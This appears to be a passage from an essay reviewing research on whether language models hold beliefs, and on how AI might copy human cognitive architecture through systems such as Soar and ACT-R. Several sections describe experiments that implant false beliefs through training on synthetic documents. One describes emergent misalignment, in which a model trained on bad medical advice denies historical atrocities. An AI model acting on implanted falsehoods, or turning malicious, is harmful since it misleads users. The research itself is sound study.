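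The starting figure is low partly because of the scoring. The original model often went along with a claim but said it came from the prompt, which counted as a failure. But people can say where they heard something and still believe it.

The trained model used the claims in some kinds of indirect reasoning nearly as often as models trained on one claim each. It was more likely than those models to back down when a user asked if it was sure and then said authoritative sources disagreed. It also struggled more with recent events, which it tended to attribute to the prompt because it had no other knowledge of them.

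Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether the model privately treated the claims as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words came up often when the original model read a false claim in the slot. In the trained model, they were about as rare for false claims as for true ones. This is evidence that the trained model wasn't simply pretending to believe the claims, though it could have doubts that don't show up as those words.

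Sutradhar and Roger tried further training that rewarded the model for acting on a claim without citing the prompt. Its belief scores rose, but they warn that the scores became harder to trust, because the training targeted the same behavior they were using to measure belief. Even if the scores are right, the model had learned to accept almost anything in one part of its prompt. This reproduces much of what beliefs do once someone has them, but very little of how people normally acquire them.

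### Are beliefs stored separately?

In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that networks of this general type contain nothing that fits our common-sense idea of a belief. We normally think of beliefs as separate items. Suppose an agent believes both that it will rain and that a friend wants to borrow its umbrella. Either belief would be a reason to take the umbrella, and we assume there is a fact about which one led the agent to take it on a particular morning.

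Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge 16 sentences about animals, such as "Dogs have fur". Information about every sentence was spread over the same weights, so they could not point to a part that stored the fact about fur. They trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, and its weights differed from the first network's throughout. They concluded that it made no sense to ask which stored belief had caused an answer. If human minds worked the same way, they said, people wouldn't have beliefs as common sense understands them.

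The probe experiments answer part of this argument. A state can be separate without having its own location, because researchers can still read and change a direction that runs across thousands of activations. To find out why a language model recommended the umbrella, an experimenter could alter its state for "it will rain", leave its state for "a friend wants the umbrella" alone, and see whether the recommendation changed. Ramsey, Stich and Garon could reply that activations disappear after each use, while beliefs last. But a lasting belief might be a disposition in the weights to produce the right activations when the subject comes up, much as a person's belief about where the umbrella is becomes active only when they are about to go out.

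The implanting experiments bear on how the weights store these dispositions. Direct editing assumes that each fact has its own entry linking a subject to an object, and it did poorly on claims with many connected details. Making more edits for each claim didn't consistently help. These results fit Ramsey, Stich and Garon's view, but they could also reflect a limitation of the editing method, which has trouble with long sentences.

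Another result, however, suggests that an implanted belief is more separable than Ramsey, Stich and Garon would have expected. Slocum and colleagues usually implanted a claim by training a set of small additions to the model's weights, but the smallest possible additions also worked well when trained for ten passes through the documents instead of one. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, such an addition affects up to a million numbers, but 2,000 numbers are enough to specify it. An engineer could subtract the additions and recover the original model exactly. Beliefs from the original training may not be as easy to separate.

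Implanted beliefs also have side effects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this kind of training, including training on false facts, leaves traces in a model's activations. Slocum and colleagues found such traces even when the model was reading unrelated web pages, but could reduce them by mixing in ordinary text. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* gives average scores for how true an 8-billion-weight model took ordinary statements to be. Before training, true statements such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" scored 0.90 and false ones 0.02. After training on the claim that mathematics varies from place to place, true statements scored 0.70 and false ones 0.03. Sutradhar and Roger similarly found that models trained on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

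We should expect a change in one belief to affect some others. Anyone who came to think that arithmetic changes with location ought to become less sure of many other things. But that doesn't explain why a model should become worse at recognizing that Hogwarts is fictional. Present evidence suggests that language models have beliefs that researchers can add and test one by one, but that these beliefs are less independent of one another than people commonly assume.

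### Why inner readings need behavior

Friedman and Duede think research of this kind relies too heavily on fragile readings of models' internal states. The results can depend on which concepts researchers look for. In the Othello research, for example, simple probes did much better when used to detect "my disc" and "your disc" instead of "black" and "white". Similarly, a probe meant to detect truth could be detecting "what experts widely believe", since both would give the same results on almost any convenient set of sentences.

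Their main worry is that a probe can't distinguish believing a claim from accepting it. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. An engineer may design a bridge on the assumption that every truck will be fully loaded without believing it. An accepted claim can cohere with others, apply across subjects and guide action, so it could meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard. The usual test is to change the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable across settings, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. The engineer would drop the assumption about trucks if she were estimating next year's toll revenue.

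Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start by studying how models behave across many realistic situations, and use probes and similar tools to support this work. They compare this to neuroscience, where others have argued that nobody can understand a brain from its circuits alone.

This is a strong objection to relying on a probe by itself, and the results for prompted models support it. It has less force against the implanting experiments, most of which tested behavior. Slocum and colleagues also varied the stakes by placing models in situations where acting on the false claim would cause real harm. Models told to pretend became much less likely to act on subtle claims and claims about invented past events, while models trained on documents mostly continued to act on them. We would expect this difference if the prompted models only accepted the claims and the trained models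 believed them. The trained models' attitude toward egregious claims looks more like acceptance, or like a belief that exists in some contexts and not others. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it.

Behavior can also mislead. Sutradhar and Roger's extra training changed what their model said about its sources, but they couldn't tell from its answers alone whether anything else had changed, so they examined its internal states. A state is a much better candidate for a belief when measurements of the model's internal states agree with its behavior, as they did for the more plausible claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted through documents.

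Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similarly mixed conclusion about language models in general. They argue that there is a good case for internal representations under several leading theories of representation, including those based on information, causes and a state's history. They find it less clear that these representations guide action as beliefs do. The implanting experiments strengthen the case that they do, since the false claims affected the code and estimates that models produced. However, the experiments tested isolated facts rather than the large network of connected beliefs that a person relies on.

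## Do language models act as a single believer would?

Someone who thinks rain is likely will usually say so, take an umbrella and accept an even bet on rain. These responses fit together because they come from the same belief. The experiments with implanted claims mostly followed one false belief at a time, so they don't establish whether a model's ordinary judgments fit together like this. If a model puts the chance of rain at 70% in one conversation and turns down an even bet on rain in the next, it's hard to say what it believes.

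### One credence behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder tested nine models for this kind of agreement. The models ranged from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model judged 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model read a short profile of a patient, such as a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure, and judged whether he had chronic kidney disease.
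- **Werewolf.** In this game, some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to find them. The model read what one player could see and judged whether another player was a werewolf.
- **Social science.** The model read about an experiment and judged whether one group of participants would have a higher average result than the other.

For each case, the model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, with the answer given as a number from 0 to 1, a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no rule for deciding, and the other 12 presented four decisions in three ways each. For example, one version of the screening decision was to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least one third. Another stated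 that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. The third was a bet that won 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point if not.

These three prompts pose the same problem to anyone who only wants the best average result. For someone with a credence of *z* that the patient is ill, the bet has an expected value of 2*z* − (1 − *z*) = 3*z* − 1 points, which is positive when *z* is above one third. The other decisions had thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

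Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden credence, *z*, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They described each yes-or-no decision with this formula:

logit Pr(act) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. A probability of 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4, so its logit is ln(0.25), or −1.39. The number *b* measures how sharply the model's decisions depend on its credence. Together, *a* and *b* determine the threshold, the credence at which the model is as likely to act as not.

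Suppose the threshold is one third and *b* is 3. The logit of one third is −0.69, so *a* must be about 2.08 to make the right-hand side zero at the threshold. If *z* is 0.2, the right-hand side is 2.08 − 4.16 = −2.08, and the model acts with a probability of 0.11. If *z* is 0.6, the right-hand side is 2.08 + 1.22 = 3.30, and the probability is 0.96. With the same threshold but a *b* of 1, the two probabilities would be 0.33 and 0.75, so an observer who knew the model's credence would find its actions much harder to predict.

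Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. They measured concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and the strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers. Weaker models did much worse on both measures.

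For the best models, the formula still worked for a domain and a type of prompt that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. For example, it could predict a model's bets in one domain from how the model followed rules and weighed costs in the other two. Predictions of this kind explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Adding a second hidden number to the formula hardly improved the predictions. For the best models, the probability that the model stated when asked was over 90% as useful for prediction as all its other answers together, so asking such a model for its credence seems a reasonable way to find out.

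This is good evidence by an interpretationist's standard, since attributing one credence to the model predicts a wide range of its choices. But fairly simple systems can be coherent in this way. A medical calculator that turned a patient's age and blood pressure into a probability, then compared it with a threshold, would be perfectly coherent, and few people would say that it believed anything. The language models are more impressive because they handled three unrelated subjects in ordinary English. But they also wrote out their reasoning before every answer, as the prompts told them to, so a model could have worked out a probability from scratch each time and applied the rule to it, without having any credence about the patient before the question.

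All the decisions were also single choices about one yes-or-no question. The models didn't have to keep track of a credence through a long task or revise it as things happened, and most prompts specified what they should care about. The analysis left out cases in which any of a model's answers wasn't in the required format. This removed very few cases for most models but 37% of the Werewolf cases for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

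### When the answers don't fit together

Other researchers have found less coherence. Pal and colleagues (2025) reported that models' stated confidence doesn't match their actions, and Chen and colleagues (2026) reported that models' probabilities don't consistently follow Bayesian rules. Suzgun and colleagues (2025) concluded that models can't reliably distinguish what someone believes from what is known or true.

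Smolin and Wilder also found a mismatch between confidence and action, but mainly in weaker models, which often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent rule about when to act. The effect was mostly absent in the strongest models, so this failure, at least, seems to become rarer as models improve. Their experiment didn't test whether Bayesian updating improves too, because models received no new evidence about a case between prompts.

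A model could have credences and still show a mismatch of this kind. Suppose it gives a patient a 60% chance of having the disease but turns down the bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. At that credence the bet is worth 0.8 points on average, so refusing it looks like a mistake. But if the model accepts such bets whenever its credence is above 0.75 and refuses them whenever it is below, its credence still predicts what it will do. It may be cautious about bets, as many people are. The evidence against belief would be much stronger if the model's betting were unrelated to its stated probabilities.

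Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that single mistakes are even weaker evidence. Language models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", for example, but a model may receive that word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. The mistake would then reflect a limit in how the model receives text more than poor reasoning.

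Another example is an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's, and we don't conclude from this that they have no beliefs about Noah.

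Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a bad enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence that a model lacks a capacity. How bad the pattern must be depends on how closely a state has to match the role belief plays in humans to count as belief.

### Moore's paradox

A believer's claims about the world should also be consistent with its reports about its own beliefs. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could easily be true, since people often don't know when it is raining. But someone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it, and this speaker then denies believing it.

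Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognize that such sentences are odd. Eleven were downloadable models with up to 36 billion weights, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the twelfth was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers took 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and added one of three endings to each: "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". The models then judged whether the speaker made sense. Overall, they accepted the sentences ending in "but that's okay" most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them.

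The models accepted sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" no more often when they were reworded, which suggests the models hadn't just memorized that this ending is bad. Another test kept the words the same and changed the situation. A teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that", which makes sense in this situation. On average, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. It rose much less for "but that's okay", and changed little for "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where Robin says the first part herself instead of reading it. Most of the models were therefore responding to whether Robin was asserting something or just reading it out.

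Someone could reach these judgments by working out what Robin believes and what that would make her willing to say. To test whether the models did this, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and asked which sentences Robin was likely to say in each. They also gave the models a sentence and asked which situations it was likely to have come from. The two sets of answers should have matched, but they often didn't. Suppose Robin has checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe that it's open. Most of the models expected her to say that the gate wasn't closed, and ruled out "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Yet when given that sentence, they accepted this situation as a possible source. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned before answering.

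The models' written reasoning suggests another explanation, that they were recalling a rule. Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of the reasoning from the Qwen models and Claude Haiku. When the models had no information about Robin's situation, they rejected the sentence in 70% of the analyzed reasoning by citing the paradox or the rule that a sincere assertion implies belief. They never used Robin's evidence and beliefs in that reasoning to work out what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues draw this conclusion, but they warn that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer and that larger models may behave differently.

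This is weak evidence against the claim that models have beliefs, because the test was about Robin, not the model. A young child can believe that it is raining without seeing what is wrong with Moore's sentence, and a model might fully understand the sentence without believing anything. A more direct test would ask a model whether it is raining and, in a separate conversation with the same evidence, whether it believes that it is raining. If both answers come from one belief, they should change together as the evidence changes.

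### Who is the believer?

Suppose a model says in one conversation that a player is probably a werewolf, and in another conversation about the same game that she probably isn't. The model has contradicted itself if the believer is the network, with its fixed weights, but if each conversation is a separate believer, then two believers disagree.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much conversations with the same network differ. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, each wrote five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases in every domain. Smolin and Wilder then continued from each passage five times and asked for a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which passage the model had written. For example, this would happen if the average answer typically differed by 10 percentage points between passages, and answers that followed the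 same passage also differed by about 10 points.

A model's decisions after one passage were generally easier to predict from probabilities it gave after the same passage than from those it gave after a different one, though the latter were still some help. A model's views seem to start out similar in separate conversations and then diverge as it reasons. The same can happen when a person thinks about a hard problem on two different days, but the person can remember what they decided the first time, whereas two conversations with a model can run at once without either affecting the other.

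The better choice of believer may therefore depend on the belief. We can usually predict what a model will say about the capital of France just by knowing which network it is, but to predict whether it will vote against a particular player in Werewolf, it also helps to know what it has already written about her.

### Beliefs in character

A model can also play a character whose beliefs differ from its own. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play 15 historical characters. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected false claims that the character would probably have believed. Darwin's included the claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They also collected false claims on similar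 subjects that each character would have rejected.

They used four methods to get Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B to play the characters:

1. A prompt described the character, their period and what they could have known.
2. Up to 32 questions and answers gave facts about the character's life without naming them.
3. Further training, or fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate 300 answers written in the character's voice.
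4. A longer process called character training taught the model to prefer answers that fitted a written description of the character's outlook, then trained it on the character's reflections about themselves.

When the researchers asked Llama questions such as who it was and when it lived, it answered in character 100% of the time with the prompt and 98% of the time after fine-tuning. To see whether it also believed what the character believed, they used truth probes and two tests of behavior. In one test, after the model asserted a false claim, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim.

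For comparison, they also trained a model on bad medical advice. Such training can make a model malicious on many unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The table gives the results for Llama. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

| | Fine-tuning on 300 answers | Character training | Bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
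| Shift of false claims toward "true" on the probe | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Defends the false claim when challenged | 14% | 62% | 56% |
| Reasons as if the false claim were true | 35% | 70% | 82% |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others because it covers different claims. Its probe result is for claims that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, while its other two results cover a wider range of subjects. The shift of 0.12 for character training is also measured relative to the false claims that the character would have rejected. By the same measure in a later layer of the network, character training produced a shift of 0.20 and fine-tuning produced essentially none.

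The fine-tuned model was therefore mostly playing a role. It often gave up a false claim while continuing to speak as the character. The characters' modesty, which the researchers noted in Darwin's case, doesn't seem to explain this, because the same fine-tuned models defended their position 65% of the time when the claim was true and the character would have accepted it. The models seem to have distinguished true claims from those that were only part of the role. With the lighter methods, prompts and examples, models defended the characters' mistakes even less.

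After character training, it becomes harder to distinguish a model from the character it plays. Llama defended most of the character's false beliefs and used them in its reasoning. It was also 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern truths. The results for Qwen were similar but weaker. It defended 42% of the character's false beliefs after character training and 17% after fine-tuning. As with the implanted claims, behavioral tests matter here because a probe alone can mislead.

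The model trained on bad medical advice is harder to interpret. It defended false claims on every subject, including ordinary facts for which the probe found almost no shift. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that this partly reflects a general tendency to stand by its claims. They also think that this training changes the model's view of the world, whereas fine-tuning only leads it to adopt a character it could already play.

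A model that plays roles could still have beliefs, just as an actor playing Darwin has beliefs that help explain why the performance stays on script. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) notes that comparisons with role-play usually assume that someone is playing the role. A skeptic could instead say that the network produces characters without being one, much as a novel contains characters but has no beliefs. The fine-tuning results are some evidence against this, because the model treated true and false claims differently while the character stayed the same. That difference could come from the network's own picture of the world, or from the assistant character that its developers had trained it to play earlier. Both explanations predict much the same results, because a good assistant also tries to say what is true.

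### Is the model only imitating believers?

Skeptics can offer a simpler explanation for many of these results. People who believe it is raining write things that fit this belief, and a model trained to predict their writing will write similar things. If training explains what the model writes, we don't need to suppose it believes anything.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this objection needs two further claims. One is that the two explanations compete, so accepting the explanation from training means giving up the one from belief. The other is that the explanation from training is better.

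Training a model to predict the next word may not rule out its having beliefs. Next-word prediction includes many different tasks. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and predicting the end of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. A model could memorize both answers, but nothing about the training prevents it from learning to add or to draw conclusions. Similarly, states that work like beliefs might help a model predict what believers write, much as Goldstein and Levinstein think representing the world would. We can't tell how a model imitates people just from knowing that developers trained it to do so.

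Even if the explanations compete, the one from training may not be better. It is simpler because it doesn't mention beliefs, but simplicity decides the matter only when two explanations are otherwise equally good. Someone can explain almost any output afterwards by saying that the model was predicting likely text, but this doesn't help much in predicting the output in advance. Suppose a model gives a patient a 25% chance of having kidney disease, and someone then offers it a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise. An observer who knows the model's credence can predict that a coherent model will probably accept, because the bet is favorable at any probability above 20%. Knowing only that the model predicts text isn't enough to make that prediction.

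The objection is stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that it may well succeed against a model's reports of conscious experience, since human writing is full of such reports and a model could reproduce them without having the experiences. The same seems true when a model writes "I believe". Imitation also seems to explain the results on Moore's paradox well, since the models repeated a rule that philosophers have often written about but didn't apply it consistently to Robin.

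It explains the coherent decisions less easily. The people whose writing the models learned from disagree with one another, and the same person may be bold about bets and cautious about medicine. A model that only produced a typical response to each prompt would probably use different thresholds for bets and screening decisions. The weaker models did something like this, but the strongest hardly did. A skeptic could answer that developers trained the strongest models to imitate one careful, consistent person. But to do that for patients and games it has never seen, a model must somehow reach the same estimate whichever question it gets and base its choice on that estimate. A functionalist would ask how this differs from having a credence.

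A more ambitious version of the objection is that the way models learn rules out real understanding. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's training never involves sharing thoughts with a listener, so the meaning people find in its text is an illusion. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with Putnam's example of an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand. The ant has never seen Churchill and wasn't trying to draw him, so the line isn't a picture of him. But the ant's success is a single accident, and asking for Churchill in a hat would not make the ant any more likely to draw one. A language model's decisions do change when a patient's age or the terms of a bet are changed, and in the strongest models they usually change in the direction you would expect from a credence.

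## What would it mean for AI to copy human cognitive architecture?

A language model's choices can all fit one credence even if the model arrives at that credence in a way no person does. A cognitive architecture is the part of a mind that stays fixed while its contents change: its memory stores, its forms of representation, its basic processes and the links between them. An AI's architecture could resemble the human one loosely or in great detail, so anyone who predicts that AI will copy human architecture needs to specify how much has to match.

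### Three levels of description

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr described information-processing systems at three levels. The task level covers what a system works out and why. The algorithm level covers how it represents information and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

Two systems can match at one level and differ at the next. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, both had the task of finding a strong move in each position, but they used different methods. Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in three minutes. A grandmaster examines perhaps a few hundred in that time and relies on familiar patterns to decide which moves deserve attention. A laptop and a phone running the same chess program match at the algorithm level but differ in implementation, because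 they have different chips.

The agent with the umbrella could also do its task in more than one way. In the earlier example, a dark sky, a dry forecast and thinning clouds together lowered its credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.1. It could calculate this by multiplying odds (1 × 7/3 × 1/9 × 3/7 = 1/9, which is a credence of 0.1). Or it could imagine 10,000 mornings, half of them rainy, and discard those that don't fit the evidence. On average, that would leave 105 rainy mornings and 945 dry ones, so 10% of the remaining mornings would be rainy.

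These methods go wrong in different ways. An agent that imagined only 100 mornings would have about ten left at the end, so its credence would vary a lot between attempts, while an agent that multiplied odds would get 0.1 every time. Psychologists use differences like this, along with response times, to work out which algorithm people use.

Memory stores and forms of representation belong to the algorithm level. An AI that copied human cognitive architecture would match people at that level but could still run on silicon. Common-sense platitudes about belief mostly describe the task, but they also constrain the algorithm if they require separate inner states for belief and desire.

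### Functional and structural models

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between functional and structural models of the mind. A functional model only has to produce the outputs that a person would, while a structural model also has to produce them by the mechanisms that a theory of human cognition describes. This sense of "functional" is narrower than in "functionalism", since most functionalists about belief care about inner states as well as outputs. The distinction is also a matter of degree. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener joked in 1945 that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one, but any useful model leaves something out.

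Their test case is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that another group trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. That group proposed it as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. In one of the experiments, the two-step task, a player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. The player then picks one of two aliens, who may have treasure. The chances of finding it drift during the game.

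Suppose the first rocket happens to go to the second rocket's usual planet, and the player finds treasure there. A player who just repeats whatever choice led to treasure will take the first rocket again, while one who uses a belief about where the rockets usually go will switch to the second. People use a mix of both strategies.

Da Pelo and colleagues list four features that theories of human learning attribute to people who play this game:

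- They adjust their estimates after each reward.
- They work out a rocket's value from where it is likely to go.
- They remember their first choice until they see the result.
- They can keep only three or four items in mind at once.

The features' weights add up to 1. Centaur gets credit for remembering its first choice, because its prompt includes the whole history of the game, but it gets credit for no other feature. Remembering the first choice has a weight of 1/6, and the remaining 5/6 counts as merely functional. The ratio of functional to structural is therefore (5/6) ÷ (1/6 + 0.01), or about 4.7, where the 0.01 prevents division by zero. A ratio below 1 would suggest a humanlike mechanism.

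They also gave information about the game to five other language models without Centaur's special training. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, although the comparison is rough because the researchers had to estimate the models' probabilities by repeated sampling. This supports their claim that a system can predict human choices without using human mechanisms.

The structural score is less convincing. Da Pelo and colleagues say that Centaur has no explicit representation of where the rockets usually go, but they infer this from its design. Othello-GPT turned out to contain a record of the board that nobody had built into it, so researchers would need to examine Centaur's activations to be sure. Its weights stay fixed during the game, but its activations change as the history of rewards gets longer, and this might do some of what learning does. A different theory of how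 people play would also produce a different list of features and perhaps a different score.

### What is there to copy?

Choosing a theory is especially hard for belief, because researchers disagree about most of the features a machine might copy. One is the format of thought. In 2023 Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defended the view that at least some human thinking uses a language of thought, which they characterized by six properties:

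- Discrete constituents: the thought that the dog chased the cat has separate parts for the dog, the cat and the chasing.
- Role-filler independence: the part for the dog is the same when the cat chases the dog.
- Predicate-argument structure: the thought applies a property or relation, such as chasing, to particular things.
- Logical operators: the code has elements that work like "not", "and", "or" and "if".
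- Inferential promiscuity: many kinds of reasoning can use the thought, whatever process produced it.
- Abstract conceptual content: the part for "dog" applies to dogs that a person sees, hears or reads about.

*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) replies that a code could have all six properties without being like a language in the relevant sense. For example, a picture made up of pictograms has discrete parts. If this is right, researchers could find all six properties in a neural network and still not know whether it thinks in anything like sentences.

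Researchers also disagree about how people store beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe one model in which all of a person's beliefs form a single web, so a change to one can affect any other. In a rival model, people store beliefs in separate fragments. Updating a belief in one fragment need not change related beliefs elsewhere, and a person may have several copies of the same belief. Suppose someone tells a friend at breakfast that they lent their umbrella to a neighbor, then reaches for it on the way out. On the web model, they presumably failed to use a belief they had, while on the fragment model, they may have updated only one copy of a belief.

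How human a machine looks depends partly on how human beliefs are organized. Llama, for example, relied on the false law of gravity in some contexts and rejected it in others. This inconsistency seems strange if human beliefs form one web, but fairly normal if people store them in fragments.

Researchers also disagree about how people come to accept new claims. On the Cartesian theory, people first understand a claim and then accept it, reject it or suspend judgment, and accepting and rejecting involve similar processes. On the Spinozan theory, people automatically believe a claim as soon as they understand it, and rejecting it is a later step that takes effort and attention. In 1990 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues told people that various statements were true or false, and sometimes distracted them just afterward. The distraction led people to remember false statements as true, but not true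 ones as false, as the Spinozan theory predicts. In 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues found no such effect for statements that were informative when false.

The language models that learned false claims from documents labeled as false look somewhat Spinozan. But in the Spinozan theory, people can reject a claim after believing it, and the models' training included no separate step for rejecting claims.

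Psychologists agree more widely that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, though they argue about the exact number and the reason for the limit. People also form lasting beliefs throughout their lives. A standard language model has neither feature, since its prompt can hold many thousands of tokens and its weights don't change from one conversation to the next.

There is therefore no single agreed design for AI to copy. Two options each for format, storage and acceptance already give eight possible designs, and a machine could exactly match only one of them.

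### Systems built to the human plan

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon modeled human problem solving with production systems, which are sets of if-then rules. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives their example of a thermostat with four rules, one of which calls for repairs if the temperature falls below 32°F. Later researchers connected much larger sets of rules to memories and sensors. Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used architectures of this kind.

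Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the early 1980s. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a decision cycle with five phases. For a robot with an umbrella, it might go like this:

1. **Input.** A report of dark clouds enters working memory from the camera, along with anything the robot has just recalled.
2. **Elaboration.** All the rules that match the contents of working memory take effect. One adds "rain is likely". Others propose taking the umbrella and leaving it. Another rates taking it as better, because rain is likely and the robot's goal is to stay dry.
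3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure compares the ratings and chooses an action.
4. **Application.** More rules turn the choice into a command for the robot's arm.
5. **Output.** The arm receives the command, and the cycle starts again.

If the clouds clear before the robot chooses, "rain is likely" and the rating that depended on it disappear from working memory. If no rule rates the two options, Soar reaches an impasse and opens a separate workspace where the robot can, for example, simulate the result of each action. When this produces an answer, Soar usually stores a new rule so that the robot can decide immediately next time.

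This reproduces much of the role of belief, since "rain is likely" responds to evidence and combines with a goal to produce an action. But early Soar had trouble with standing beliefs. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, concluded that it handled skills well but left significant questions about knowledge of facts and events, mainly because it learned only by making new rules. Later versions have separate memories for facts and events. Soar now records events automatically, but an agent still has to store facts deliberately.

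John Anderson's ACT-R is mainly a tool for modeling human behavior, so it includes more human limits than Soar does. Laird (2022) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that ACT-R's working memory is a small, fixed set of buffers, while Soar's has no size limit. ACT-R also uses one rule at a time, and each step represents about 50 milliseconds of human thought. To model a person finding an umbrella, ACT-R might use one rule to request the umbrella's location from long-term memory and a second to direct the hand to that location.

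Whether an agent recalls a fact depends partly on the fact's activation, which reflects how recently and how often the agent has used it. In the standard equation, each use *t* hours ago contributes 1/√*t*, and the activation is the natural logarithm of the sum of these contributions. A fact the agent used one hour ago and four hours ago has an activation of ln(1 + 0.5), or 0.41. A fact it used only once, 100 hours ago, has an activation of ln(0.1), or −2.30, and the agent may fail to recall it.

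ACT-R can therefore model the way people lose access to their beliefs. But activation estimates how useful a fact will be, not how likely it is to be true, so it isn't credence. An agent's rules also can't read the activation, although Laird suggests that access to it might help them judge how far to trust a memory.

ACT-R adds a buffer's contents to long-term memory whenever the buffer clears, without a separate decision to accept them. This seems closer to the Spinozan theory than Soar's deliberate storage of facts does. So even the two best-known attempts to copy the human mind differ on the size of working memory and on how beliefs form.

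Belief-desire-intention agents are based on common-sense psychology rather than laboratory research. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes how their beliefs and desires generate options, some of which the agent commits to as intentions. It keeps an intention until a particular kind of event makes it reconsider. An agent that intends to fetch its umbrella won't reconsider whenever a cloud moves, but it might if it learns that someone has taken the umbrella. This design matches the everyday role of belief very closely, as an analytic functionalist would want, while a psychofunctionalist would prefer ACT-R. But the basic design has no mechanism for learning, and programmers usually write its plans in advance.

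One Soar system, with more than 8,000 rules, flew simulated American military aircraft. Another, Rosie, learned more than 60 games and puzzles from human instructions. But Sumers and colleagues say that cognitive architectures became less popular in AI because they worked only in settings that people could describe in logical terms, and because they needed many rules written in advance.

Laird rated Soar on 15 capabilities of a humanlike mind and judged that it had eight, partly had five, and lacked two, a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. After 40 years of work, he still felt that something essential was missing, especially the ability to learn new abstract concepts without close human help. Soar's memories have held tens of millions of items, so a lack of storage doesn't explain this. Soar could use beliefs once it had them, but it couldn't acquire the vast background knowledge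 that people rely on.

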